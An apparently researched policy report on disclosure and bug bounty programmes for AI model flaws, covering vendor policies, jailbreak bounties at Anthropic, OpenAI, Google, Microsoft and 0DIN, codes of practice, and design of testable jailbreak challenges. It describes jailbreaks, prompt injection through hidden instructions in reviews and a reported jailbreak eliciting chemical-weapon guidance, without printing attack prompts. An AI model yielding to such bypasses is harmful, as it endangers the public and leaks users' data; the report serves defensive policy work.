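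They found no reporting channel for 96 vendors, or 36%. Those companies publish no address for reporting even ordinary security holes. Another 16% had a disclosure policy but paid nothing, 8% offered little more than a contact address, and 40% ran a bounty.

Far fewer vendors, 48 or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The paper classifies 29 vendors as covering AI flaws in their ordinary scheme, usually by listing what was in or out of scope. Nine actively supported reports of AI flaws, five of them through a dedicated channel. Eight more sent such reports to a separate channel that paid nothing, and seven refused them. (These groups add up to 53 rather than 48, so the paper's counts are slightly inconsistent.) The largest group, 115 vendors or 44%, had some way to report security problems but did not address AI. Nearly all of the 39% of vendors that the paper labels "restrictive"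 had no channel for reporting flaws of any kind, so the label does not show widespread hostility to AI reports.

Payment was rarer still. Just 33 vendors, one in eight, ran a bounty with published rewards that applied to AI flaws.

Governance codes are aimed mainly at providers of generative AI models, and these companies did better than the rest. Of these providers, 48% addressed AI flaws and only 8% had no channel for reporting flaws. Among vendors of data science and machine-learning platforms, 68% had no channel.

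A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover it in practice. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has fixed a prompt injection flaw although its policy doesn't mention AI. Another 49 vendors whose policies don't mention AI use outside bounty platforms, such as HackerOne, whose forms let a finder mark a report as an AI flaw. But the finder can't tell in advance whether the vendor will accept it. Piao and colleagues could not see the terms of private bounties and may have missed some reporting channels, though a researcher trying to report a flaw would probably have missed them too.

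These policies are changing fast. Seven companies revised their terms on AI in 2023, at least twenty did so in 2024, and more than fifteen had done so in 2025 by August. Seven of the 2025 revisions addressed AI for the first time, so the scores from the end of 2024 were already becoming outdated when Wang and colleagues published them.

It is unclear how much of this growth the government commitments caused. Of the nine vendors that Piao and colleagues judged most welcoming to AI reports, three said they followed frameworks such as the White House commitments or the Hiroshima code. But the growth followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which set off wide public discussion of jailbreaks and prompt injection, so companies might well have revised their policies without the commitments.

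### What policies cover and what goes wrong

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. The incidents ran to the end of 2024 and involved 47 of the vendors in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents. Only 5% of vendors accepted vulnerability reports about these problems.

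The policies concentrated on technical attacks. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, for example, gave a lot of space to model theft and to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err. Each of these accounted for less than a tenth of the incidents. Few vendors would therefore have accepted a job applicant's report that a hiring model marks down women, but more would have accepted a report of a way to copy the model.

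The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the database depends heavily on news coverage and public submissions. Misinformation is designed to attract attention, while a company can fix a security hole quietly and an intruder may go unnoticed. Counting incidents also gives an offensive answer the same weight as the theft of an entire model.

Even if the gap is as wide as it looks, that does not necessarily mean companies should pay for every biased or false answer. Piao and colleagues do not recommend this, but suggest that vendors track such problems through dedicated reporting channels and usage monitoring, and share the data with outside researchers.

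### Who pays for jailbreaks

The White House promise was partly about unsafe behaviour, so paying for jailbreaks is a harder test of whether developers kept it. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, checked whether seven developers ran a bounty for universal jailbreaks. Only Anthropic did, paying up to $25,000.

Google's programme for reports of abuse accepted prompt attacks and training-data extraction but excluded jailbreaks. Meta paid only for privacy and security issues. OpenAI had offered safety researchers early access to its models but had announced no payments. The Future of Life Institute listed nothing for DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI. xAI and Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments and so promised incentives of some kind, though not a bounty.

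Wang and colleagues had given Google, Meta and OpenAI at least one of the two points each. The results are compatible, because a company can add AI to its security bounty but pay nothing to someone who gets its model to give dangerous advice. Such a bounty meets the White House promise under the narrower reading. If the promise was meant to cover unsafe behaviour, Anthropic was the only one of the four signatories in this comparison whose bounty clearly met it.

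The newest edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers nine companies and evidence up to 3 June 2026. Bug bounties are one of six indicators in its risk assessment section. The seven reviewers grade the section as a whole, so the C+ that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received there is not a grade for their bounties. The indicator's title refers to "system vulnerabilities" rather than universal jailbreaks, so it is risky to compare the two editions.

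The Future of Life Institute now credits Meta with bounties that "cover catastrophic risk factors". But *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026) lists Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) among the developers that explicitly exclude jailbreaks and objectionable model output. Both accounts could be right if Meta pays for certain dangerous failures but doesn't accept jailbreaks in general. Otherwise, one of them is wrong or out of date.

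According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies run bounties for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and researchers have to apply to join. Anthropic also has an unpaid channel, open to anyone, for jailbreaks that get its Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. It set this up after the US government reportedly had the model suspended over its cyber capabilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the channel's openness to that pressure, which is plausible, since Anthropic's weapons bounty remains much more closed.

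### Whether anyone answers

In February 2024 one reviewer, acting in a personal capacity, examined how companies that had made commitments to the US or UK government handled reports of flaws, and sent them test reports. The results were so poor that a company could have reached the top five just by listing an email address and replying to messages. Companies did much better on cybersecurity than on flaws in models. The reviewer found every company's press contact within minutes, so the companies knew how to make themselves easy to reach.

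Google and Nvidia received perfect scores in this exercise, which tested whether a company would accept a report. Nvidia's route for reporting model flaws was exceptionally easy to use. But Nvidia is also one of the eight companies that Wang and colleagues gave a zero, because their indicators measure whether a company offers a reward. Someone who mainly wants a dangerous flaw fixed might reasonably prefer Nvidia's unpaid channel to a bounty that excludes the flaw.

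The exercise is nearly three years old and was one person's work, and a test report may not get the attention that a real flaw would. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a real flaw, emailing a universal jailbreak to the safety address that xAI's bounty rules give for model issues. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, xAI sent only an automated reply.

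They also tried the reporting tools built into Google's products. A user can mark an answer as unsafe but can't describe the method used to get it, and receives no acknowledgement. A separate form for legal complaints warns that Google may take no action.

These few accounts come from two people who are campaigning for an independent body to handle jailbreak reports. Gleave also runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers. Still, if a report about a chemical weapon gets no human reply, less alarming reports to the same address probably do no better.

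### The low scorers since 2024

In their account of policies up to August 2025, Piao and colleagues name three of the eight companies that scored zero. They list Apple and Nvidia among the vendors that handle AI flaws under their existing policies, only some of which offer payment. They list Cohere among those with a separate, unpaid channel for AI issues.

None of this is clear evidence of a new bounty. Apple's change of status may be only a difference of opinion. Its bounty already covered the cloud system that runs some of its AI features, but Wang and colleagues had decided that this did not count. Piao and colleagues do not name IBM, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI or Stability AI in any of their groups.

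The evidence of change is firmer at OpenAI, which already had full marks. On 25 March 2026, the company opened a public bounty for safety and abuse risks that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities.

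## Why few codes require rewards, and how a clause could be written

Drafters seldom explain what they left out, so most explanations of why few codes require bounties are guesses based on the finished texts. The EU code is a partial exception because its chairs and vice-chairs, the independent experts who wrote it, published drafts with notes on what they had changed and why. A German lobbying register also holds two of the papers companies wrote about those drafts.

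| Explanation | Is it on record? | Texts it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Codes set outcomes and leave methods open | Yes, in the EU drafters' notes | EU code, on monitoring models after release |
| Rules for ordinary software ask for a channel, not payment | Inferred | British cyber security code, ETSI standard |
| Nobody agrees on which model flaws deserve payment | Yes, in the UK government's 2023 paper | The same paper |
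| Small firms cannot bear the cost of triage | Inferred | British cyber security code, ETSI standard |
| Publicity about bypasses may cause harm | Inferred, on thin evidence | None clearly |
| Selected experts do the job better | Inferred from what drafters made compulsory | EU code, Seoul commitments |

### Outcomes and methods

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) came much closer than the final code to asking for a bounty on model behaviour. In Measure 16.2, on testing after release, the drafters encouraged companies to "actively incentivise external assessment", for example through bug bounties. To judge whether a company had done so, they proposed an indicator with parts that an auditor could have answered yes or no: bounty programmes with clear success criteria, rewards in money or computing time, and guarantees against retaliation.

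Both the encouragement and the indicator later disappeared. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) dropped every performance indicator, strengthened the reporting commitments instead, and told readers not to expect any indicators in the final version. Oliver and colleagues gave no reason specific to bounties, which seem to have been removed as part of this wider cut. For model behaviour, the final code lists bounties only as one of eleven example methods.

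The drafters explained in the second draft why those methods are examples. They had not wanted to prescribe a "fixed, inflexible and potentially inappropriate single technique" for monitoring models after release, and preferred a measure that each company could meet in a way that suited its business. For instance, a developer that runs a model on its own servers can study its logs, but one that lets people download the model cannot. The drafters also feared that a fixed list of safety measures would go out of date or even become counterproductive. Oliver and colleagues added the principle that the code should recognise less burdensome alternatives that are at least as safe.

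This is good evidence for why bounties ended up on an optional list, but it doesn't explain why other methods did not. Samwald and colleagues specify several methods in the final code. They call for multi-factor authentication and at least 256-bit encryption, or equivalents, and they require a company's report to the AI Office to include at least five random samples from each relevant model evaluation. Apparently the drafters named a method when they thought it was settled or essential, and they didn't think that about paying for jailbreaks.

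### The software precedents

Ordinary software has had written rules on outside reporting for years. The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 covers how vendors receive vulnerability reports and publish fixes, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers how they handle reports internally. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, requires manufacturers to have a coordinated disclosure policy. None of the three requires vendors to pay for reports. An AI security code based on these rules will naturally require a reporting channel without requiring a reward, as the British code and the ETSI standard do.

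That account is plausible, but the British record has too little detail to confirm it. In *Aligning Global Standards*, a post about a workshop on the British code, the bug bounty company HackerOne reports asking for more clarity about how officials used industry's input. If a participant with a direct interest in the subject had trouble following the process, an outsider is unlikely to find out why a bounty clause is missing.

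The European drafts show that a code can go further than the standards it cites. The second draft refers companies to the Cyber Resilience Act for general cybersecurity practice and to a NIST catalogue of security controls for testing their defences. One of the NIST controls it cites, RA-5(11), calls for a public reporting channel, but in the same measure the drafters also asked for "competitive bug bounty programs". The final version, by Samwald and colleagues, is narrower. It limits the bounty to public-facing endpoints, whereas the draft invited the public to take part in security testing in general.

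The EU code makes its strongest call for bounties in security, even though written precedent for them is weakest there, because security rules ask only for a reporting channel. Companies have paid for security holes since the 1990s, and that practice probably did more than any standard to make a security bounty seem like a normal request. Bounties for jailbreaks began only in 2024, the year of the code's second draft.

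### Defining a flaw worth paying for

In Britain, the best documented reason is that a payable flaw is hard to define. The UK government gave this reason in 2023 when it declined to apply the bug bounty model directly. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, Kate S of the NCSC and Robert Kirk of the AI Security Institute later listed two questions as still open: what incentives participants need and how to judge the severity of a bypass. Severity is especially hard to judge when nobody knows where the model is in use, because the same bypass might be harmless in a shop's chat assistant but alarming in a system that orders chemicals for a laboratory.

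The difficulty of defining success rules out only a single definition for the whole industry. Anthropic defined it for one bounty as detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, and a code could leave the definition to each company, as the European indicator did by specifying only "clear success criteria". Success is also much harder to define for some flaws than for others. Reasonable people may disagree about whether an answer is biased, but they will rarely disagree about whether it explains how to make a nerve agent.

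### Triage costs and publicity

A company that invites reports has to read them, and according to Infosecurity Magazine, Kate S and Kirk warn that the overheads could be significant. The EU drafters worried specifically about small firms. Oliver and colleagues wanted simpler ways for them to comply, and the second draft set lower targets for them in several places. One indicator set a target of 10% of research hours on exploratory safety work for larger companies and zero for small ones.

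But the bounty indicator had no exemption for small companies. If cost to small firms had been the objection, the drafters could have added the exemption they used elsewhere instead of dropping the indicator. They also assumed that only a few companies would make models advanced enough to fall under these rules. Cost to small firms is a better explanation for the British code and the ETSI standard, because both also cover organisations that only use a model, such as the online shop with the chat assistant. A duty to pay for every valid report could cost the shop more than the assistant saves. This is a guess at the British drafters' reasoning.

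The evidence that fear of publicity kept bounties out is even weaker. Kate S and Kirk ask how public such programmes should be. But the second draft proposed that evaluators wait 60 days before publishing, and the final code cut the usual wait to 30 business days. Drafters who mainly feared publicity would be unlikely to shorten the wait.

Payment can also help keep a bypass secret, because a company can make confidentiality a condition of the reward. Someone who expects nothing from the company is free to post the method online. Advertising a bounty may lead more people to look for bypasses, including some with bad intentions, but that is a reason to vet participants.

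### Experts before the public

Participants in the EU consultation mainly disagreed about assessment by selected experts, and bounties were a side issue. According to the notes in the second draft, AI companies objected to strict rules on outside assessment before release. They thought the supply of assessors was immature, feared that compulsory assessment would become a form of pre-approval, and thought it might be unnecessary and burdensome. Other participants wanted compulsory testing. Few respondents had objected to the first draft's version of Measure 16.2, which covers testing after release.

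Safety advocates also focused on the experts. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, complained that the third draft's safeguards were much weaker than the first draft's, but welcomed changes that made it harder for companies to exempt themselves from independent assessment. Negotiators have limited attention and goodwill, so a modest item like a bounty can easily drop out even if nobody opposes it.

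Putting experts first makes sense because evaluators who get the version of a model with the fewest safeguards can find out what it could do if its safeguards failed, and a developer can hardly offer that version to the public. A bounty tests whether the safeguards on the released model hold up when many people attack them over a long period. Experts' advantage at the first task is no reason to go without a bounty for the second. The drafting notes do not compare the two, so we can only infer that the drafters thought expert testing made bounties unnecessary, because they made only the testing compulsory.

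### What Microsoft and HackerOne wanted

Microsoft compared bounties with giving outside evaluators access to models, and preferred bounties. In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, it objected to giving evaluators time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access to models on request. It wanted the code to recognise approaches that do not depend on such access, "such as external research, responsible disclosure, and bug bounty programs". In a later paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft asked the drafters to make outside assessment optional. It also asked them to replace their emphasis on white-box and grey-box access (full or partial access to a model's inner workings) with more flexible approaches, including disclosure policies and bounties.

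The papers don't name a company, but the Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2026), an entry in the German lobbying register, identifies the sender as Microsoft's German subsidiary. The papers went to Germany's economics ministry on 10 February and 8 April 2025. They show what the company wanted from the code, but not whether the drafters read them.

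Microsoft stood to gain a good deal from offering a bounty instead of deep access. Deep access would have meant giving outsiders computing time, staff time and commercially sensitive information, while a bounty would have cost it little extra because it already ran one for AI. That doesn't make its arguments wrong. It pointed out that there are few qualified assessors and no agreed standards for judging them, and the drafters recorded similar complaints from AI companies generally. But a bounty would have been a poor substitute, because a bounty hunter who sees only the finished product cannot check what lies behind the safeguards.

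HackerOne's reason for wanting bounties in the code is more obvious, since it sells bounty services. Booth and Woolslayer, in *The EU's GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI*, say the company's comments during the drafting promoted red-teaming, vulnerability disclosure and bug bounties. Their post names customers for its bounty services and ends by inviting readers to get in touch. When the code came out, HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told Enterprise Security Tech, in *EU's Draft AI Code Draws HackerOne's Praise for Red-Teaming and Bug Bounties* (2025), that the company was pleased that it "retains" competitive bounties, which were already in the second draft. Booth and Woolslayer overstate the requirement when they call such measures "essential—not optional", since the code is voluntary.

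HackerOne sells bug bounty programmes, but it asks governments for less than a duty to pay rewards. In comments to the British government, HackerOne (2026) wrote that AI developers and deployers "should implement" disclosure programmes, but that operators "should consider adopting" bounties that cover discrimination and safety failures as well as security. As evidence that such bounties can work, it cited Twitter's 2021 bias competition, which it had run and in which participants found a number of confirmed problems. HackerOne's weaker wording for bounties makes similar wording from governments less surprising.

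The final code keeps compulsory access for evaluators, which Microsoft wanted to replace with bounties, and a weaker form of the security bounty HackerOne wanted. Lobbying to weaken the code is a poor explanation for the missing reward, because Microsoft was asking for more use of bounties. Companies may well have lobbied to weaken the code overall, though. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions* reports that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, found that large technology companies had lobbied hard to do so.

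### Should a code require payment?

The main argument for requiring rewards is that a model's flaws can harm people other than the developer's customers. A security hole exposes a company's own customers, so the company has a commercial reason to pay for reports of it. But if a model helps somebody build a weapon, the victims may never have used the product. The developer bears only a small part of that harm, so it will tend to spend too little on preventing it. This is a standard reason for regulation, and companies' behaviour is consistent with it, since they pay much more readily for reports of data leaks than for reports of jailbreaks.

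Searching for flaws also takes a lot of time, and few people with the necessary skills will do it only for public thanks. A reward attracts people whom a developer would never think of hiring. It is also fairly easy to verify that a developer has published an offer.

One argument for requiring only a channel and a safe harbour is that rewards do not fix a current problem, which is that companies leave reports unanswered. When xAI left Barton-Cooper's jailbreak report without a human reply, he had already done the work, so a reward would not have helped. A company that ignores reports will not become safer by promising money for them. Kate S and Kirk also warn, according to Infosecurity Magazine, that having a programme does not automatically make a model safer.

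A reporting channel and a safe harbour are also small enough burdens to ask of nearly every company. The safe harbour removes a real deterrent, and the company gives up little beyond the right to punish people who were trying to help. A compulsory reward is easier to evade. A reluctant company could comply by offering $50 for a flaw defined so narrowly that nobody will ever find one.

The second argument is stronger for most companies and most flaws, but weaker for the few developers whose models could help to cause mass casualties. These developers can afford the triage, the gap between their own losses and the public's is greatest, and the relevant flaws are among the easier ones to define. The sensible rule is therefore to require a reporting channel and a safe harbour from every developer, but a reward only from these few, and only for the worst bypasses. The rule would still have to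 prevent developers from complying with a token reward, such as a $50 bounty.

### A model clause

The following wording could go into a code or a law. It uses the EU's term "model with systemic risk" for the most advanced models.

> 1. Anyone who offers the public a general-purpose AI model, or a service built on one, shall publish a way to report security vulnerabilities and flaws in the model's behaviour. They shall reply to each report within five working days and forward it to any other company that needs it to fix the flaw. They shall not sue, ban or otherwise punish anyone who tests in good faith under their published rules.
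>
> 2. A developer that runs a model with systemic risk on its own service shall also pay, directly or through a shared scheme, for the first valid report of each severe safeguard bypass. A severe safeguard bypass is a repeatable way to get the model to give substantial help with a mass-casualty attack or a major cyberattack. The developer shall publish the criteria for a valid report and the range of rewards.
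>
> 3. Instead of making the payments in paragraph 2, a developer may pay people outside the company to search for the same bypasses in the public version of the model for as long as that version is on offer. It shall publish a description of this arrangement and its reasons for choosing it.
>
> 4. A developer covered by paragraph 2 shall publish each year how many reports or findings it received, accepted, paid for and fixed, how much it paid in total, and the median time it took to decide whether to accept one. It need not publish how any bypass works.

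Paragraph 1 applies to both the online shop and the company that built its model, so the customer who saw a stranger's order can write to either. The clause's duty to forward reports does not appear in the British or ETSI texts. Its five-working-day period matches the NCSC's template policy. A one-person business might struggle to meet that during the August holidays, and a regulator could reasonably allow it longer.

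Whether paragraph 2 applies depends on how capable the model is, not how many people the developer employs, because a small firm's model can be as dangerous as a large firm's. A small firm can use a shared scheme to spread the cost of triage. Mozilla's 0Din shows that someone other than the developer can pay the rewards. The paragraph does not cover copies that people download and run themselves. Anyone who has a model's parameters can retrain it to remove its safeguards, so a bounty for getting around them would achieve little, and the developer could not repair the downloaded copies.

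The list of flaws that earn money is short on purpose. It excludes a hiring model that marks down women, although that flaw can do serious harm and a finder could report it under paragraph 1. HackerOne would pay for such findings as well. Developers may choose to do the same, but a compulsory payment needs a test that a finder can understand beforehand, and nobody has written a good one for bias in general. The word "repeatable" lets the developer set the required success rate, because models differ and attackers can try many times. However, the developer has to commit to a rate publicly before a report arrives.

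The clause sets no minimum reward because any figure would soon be out of date. Anthropic's top payment for a universal jailbreak, for example, rose by two-thirds within about a year. But the clause requires the reward to be money. The European indicator would have allowed computing time instead, which is useful almost only to researchers with more experiments to run.

The alternatives that Microsoft listed help show what would count as an equivalent under paragraph 3. A disclosure policy would not qualify, because it pays nobody to look for flaws. Outside research would qualify only if the developer funded it and the researchers attacked the safeguards on the public version. A three-week contract with a red team before release would not qualify either, because new bypasses appear after release. A year-round contract with outside specialists would qualify, and might well be the better choice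 for some developers.

Like the EU code, the paragraph allows substitutes, but it requires the company to publish its justification, not just make it available to the AI Office. Researchers who think a substitute is inadequate can then dispute the justification.

A journalist could verify compliance with paragraphs 1 and 2 in an afternoon by looking for a reporting route, a promise not to retaliate, a test and a range of rewards. The annual numbers in paragraph 4 are meant to address cases like the $50 bounty. A developer that received 400 reports and accepted none may have excellent safeguards or an impossible test, and the published test would help readers decide which. The developer supplies the numbers and has reasons to make itself look good, but finders know whether they sent a report and whether anyone paid them. If thirty people can show that they sent valid reports in a year when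 the developer counted twelve, the regulator has a specific discrepancy to investigate.

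## Setting up a bounty: scope, access and legal terms

Before a developer starts paying for reports of flaws, it must decide which system people may attack, which failures count and what a finder has to prove. Then it must decide who may take part, what they may publish and what protects them from a lawsuit or a ban. The order matters because the early decisions limit the later ones. For example, a company that wants reports about biological weapons will find it hard to open its bounty to everyone.

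### Six current programmes

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays for universal jailbreaks that get its models to give detailed information about biological threats. OpenAI's private Bio Bounty has much the same purpose. It began as a time-limited challenge and became a standing offer in July (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI also runs the public Safety Bug Bounty, mainly for abuse of its products and for hijacked agents (AI systems that act on a user's behalf, for example by browsing the web). Google launched a separate programme for AI flaws in October 2025. Its general abuse programme had previously taken these reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* covers the company's consumer chat assistant. Mozilla's bounty, 0DIN, pays for flaws in other companies' models, and its *Program Scope*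 lists the rates.

| Programme | What counts | Who may take part | What finders may publish | Top advertised reward | Terms as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Accepted applicants | That the programme exists and that they take part | $35,000 | May 2026 |
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks that pass a fixed biology challenge | Accepted applicants | Nothing about their findings | $50,000 | July 2026 |
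| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, leaked company secrets, evasion of account controls | Public | Same rules as its security bounty | $7,500 | March 2026 |
| Google, AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Mainly attacks on other users' accounts or data | Public | Publication possible | $30,000 with bonuses | October 2025 |
| Microsoft, Copilot bounty | Security flaws that affect customers | Public | Findings, on a timetable coordinated with Microsoft | $30,000, or more at its discretion | October 2026 |
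| Mozilla, 0DIN | Jailbreaks, extracted parameters and other flaws in many companies' models | Public | Publication possible | $15,000 | June 2026 |

The top reward is a poor guide to what a particular finder can earn. 0DIN pays its top reward of $15,000 for extracting a model's parameters, but only $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak. It also advertises $100 for getting a model to reveal its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), but marks this "N/A" for every model on its list. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty pays at most $7,500 for a severe, consistently reproducible flaw, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The $172,000 maximum that Pogorelec (2026) reported in November, in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, applies to OpenAI's security bounty.

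Anthropic and OpenAI pay far more for a jailbreak than 0DIN does, but only to people they have accepted and who have signed a non-disclosure agreement. Someone unwilling to sign can offer a jailbreak to 0DIN for at most $1,000 or report it to the developer unpaid.

### Choosing the system

The rules have to name a product and a version as well as a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the challenge that preceded the standing offer, covered GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so a prompt that worked only in ChatGPT earned nothing. Microsoft accepts a flaw only if it can be reproduced on the latest, fully patched version and the finder used a personal account.

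Such limits let a judge repeat an attack under the same conditions as the finder, but they also leave gaps in coverage. After 27 July 2026, OpenAI's biology programme covered only GPT-5.6, so a person who defeated GPT-5.5 in August could not claim a reward, even if many people were still using that model.

The company also has to decide whether to test safeguards before release or test the product on sale. Testing before release leaves more time for repairs, but only testing the live system shows what an attacker would face. Anthropic has done both. In August 2024 it offered invited researchers early access to a safeguard system that it had not yet deployed. By late May 2025, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), it was moving participants to a programme on its new Claude Opus 4 model. Accepted participants now get free access to a copy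 of the latest model with the same classifiers as the public version. These classifiers are separate models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content.

Testers should be easy to tell apart from real attackers. Microsoft asks them to put a specific string of letters in their account names, and Anthropic has them register with an email address from HackerOne, the platform that hosts its bounty. Anthropic also wants to learn whether its monitoring detects the attacks, so it can't switch monitoring off for testers.

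The online shop with the chat assistant could put the assistant and its order lookup in scope, because it controls both. It should not invite people to attack the rented model behind them. Microsoft, which has the same problem with Copilot, tells anyone who finds a vulnerability in an OpenAI model to report it to OpenAI.

### Deciding which failures count

Google and Microsoft mostly pay for flaws that can hurt someone other than the person using the model. *Establishing Reward Criteria for Reporting Bugs in AI Products* (Crisp and Keller, 2023) sets out Google's version of this test. Hidden instructions that change a victim's account were in scope, but a jailbreak in the finder's own session was not. Extracting training data counted if the data was sensitive and not public. Extracting a model's parameters counted if the model was confidential and the finder recovered them exactly. A harmful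 answer that anyone could already find online did not count.

Google's 2025 programme kept the main exclusion and does not cover content-based issues such as hallucinations, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Microsoft also excludes prompt injection that affects only the attacker. Under this test, the shop would pay someone who shows that hidden instructions in a product review can make the assistant send a customer's address to a stranger, but not a customer who persuades the assistant to write something obscene.

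The test is easy to apply and suits the shop well. It fails for a model that can explain how to make a weapon, because the danger starts in the attacker's own session and the victims are not users. A developer of such a model needs a separate rule, which is roughly what OpenAI has. Its Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks, and OpenAI sends researchers interested in those to its private campaigns on particular kinds of harm.

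The Safety Bug Bounty covers some flaws beyond ordinary security, such as an agent performing a forbidden action on OpenAI's own website at scale, or ways for a user to evade a ban. For flaws not on its list, OpenAI may pay if there is a direct path to user harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second condition concerns how easy the flaw is to fix rather than how much harm it could do, and it echoes OpenAI's 2023 reason for excluding model safety issues. A grave flaw that nobody knows how to fix could therefore earn no reward, although the company would surely want to hear about it.

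Companies also refuse to pay for reports of flaws they already know about, and finders cannot see which flaws those are unless the company tells them. Microsoft excludes any type of flaw for which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations", but its bounty terms do not name the types. Anthropic, by contrast, warns in the May 2026 policy for its public security bounty that it is already reworking the permission prompt in Claude Code, its coding tool, and will probably close reports of ways around that prompt as duplicates. A short public list of known problems takes a company little effort and can save an outsider weeks of unpaid work.

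Organizers should also tell finders where to send reports that the bounty excludes. Microsoft accepts reports of harmful content through the same portal as security reports, under the heading "AI derived harm", even though they earn no bounty. OpenAI moves reports between its safety and security bounties, so a finder who picks the wrong one doesn't have to start again.

### A testable rule: OpenAI's biology challenge

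People who report ordinary security flaws usually supply a working demonstration. Microsoft also asks for the ID of the conversation in which the flaw appeared. A universal jailbreak is harder to prove because the claim covers requests that nobody has tried yet. OpenAI instead tests whether the jailbreak works on a short set of questions.

In the April 2026 version, a participant had to find one prompt that got GPT-5.5 to answer five biosafety questions without triggering moderation, starting from a chat with no earlier messages. The first person to submit such a prompt would win $25,000. To check an entry, a judge opens a new chat in the right product, enters the prompt and the questions, and watches for a block. These steps require no knowledge of biology. The judge also does not have to decide how serious the bypass is or what OpenAI's policy was meant to forbid, because the company settled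 both when it chose the questions.

It is harder to judge whether the model has "successfully" answered a question. A model can give a fluent answer that would fail in a laboratory, or a correct one that adds nothing to what a textbook says. An expert has to mark the answers, preferably against a scheme that the organiser wrote before seeing any entries. Anthropic marks answers for detail and accuracy on an internal rubric and pays on a sliding scale. This rewards partial success more predictably than OpenAI's discretionary awards for "partial wins", but participants still have to trust a marking scheme they may not have seen.

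The exam also leaves out bypasses that would matter to an attacker. Someone seeking help with a weapon could use five different prompts, one for each question. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) partly allowed for this. It set ten questions on biology and chemistry, and offered $25,000 for answering them all with a single prompt and $10,000 to the first team to answer them all with several. The 2026 version dropped the $10,000 award and half of the questions.

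The challenge gets much harder as the number of questions grows. Suppose a prompt has an independent 80% chance of working on each question. Its chance of clearing every question in one run is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 33%, for five questions and 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 11%, for ten. An attacker who needs only one answer would still get it four times in five. Real results are probably less independent, since a prompt that gets past the safeguards on one question will often get past them on the next. Even so, an all-or-nothing rule understates the danger of an unreliable bypass.

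The published rule does not specify how many attempts a prompt gets, and it is unclear whether the five questions go into one chat or five. OpenAI may well explain both to the people it accepts. Anyone copying the design should put both details in the rules, along with a pass mark such as three successful runs out of five. OpenAI sets a similar pass mark for hijacked agents.

Finally, participants who know the questions can tailor a prompt to them. Anthropic, for example, shares its questions with everyone it accepts. An organiser can guard against this by holding back a few similar questions and trying each winning prompt on them before calling it universal.

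### Public or invited access

A public bounty brings in people the company would never have thought to ask. It works well when a report is dangerous only until the company fixes the flaw, as with a fault in the shop's order lookup. In biology, some of the material remains dangerous even after the fix. The list of questions shows which facts the developer believes an attacker most needs. A successful participant has the answers and a method that other people could use to get more. Security specialists call this an information hazard, meaning true information that could cause harm if it spread.

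Both biology programmes therefore require an application. OpenAI asks for a name, an affiliation and a description of experience. It also invites people from a vetted list of biology red-teamers. When Anthropic first advertised its programme in 2024, it wanted experienced AI security researchers or people who had shown skill at finding jailbreaks.

These criteria are better at measuring skill than intentions. A capable person with a respectable employer and bad motives could pass. Vetting does let the company link each account to a name, which should discourage misuse and make it easier to investigate. It probably also deters some good finders, such as unaffiliated amateurs and people who prefer to remain anonymous. A developer running a closed bounty should still accept unpaid reports from everyone else, since a stranger may discover a dangerous bypass by accident.

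Companies also restrict access for reasons other than hazard. In 2024 and 2025, Anthropic said it invited participants so that it could give them timely feedback, so it was partly limiting the number of reports. For a month in early 2026, Microsoft ran a bounty on its workplace assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, that was open only to participants in a live hacking event, even though it covered ordinary security flaws. Even Anthropic's public security bounty excludes people on sanctions lists and residents of countries under US sanctions.

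A developer that wants many participants without the risk of revealing dangerous information could test its safeguards on a harmless substitute topic. For example, it could set its classifiers to block questions about a fictional poison and invite the public to get past them. This would show how well the blocking works, but not whether the model's answers about real weapons are accurate enough to help anyone.

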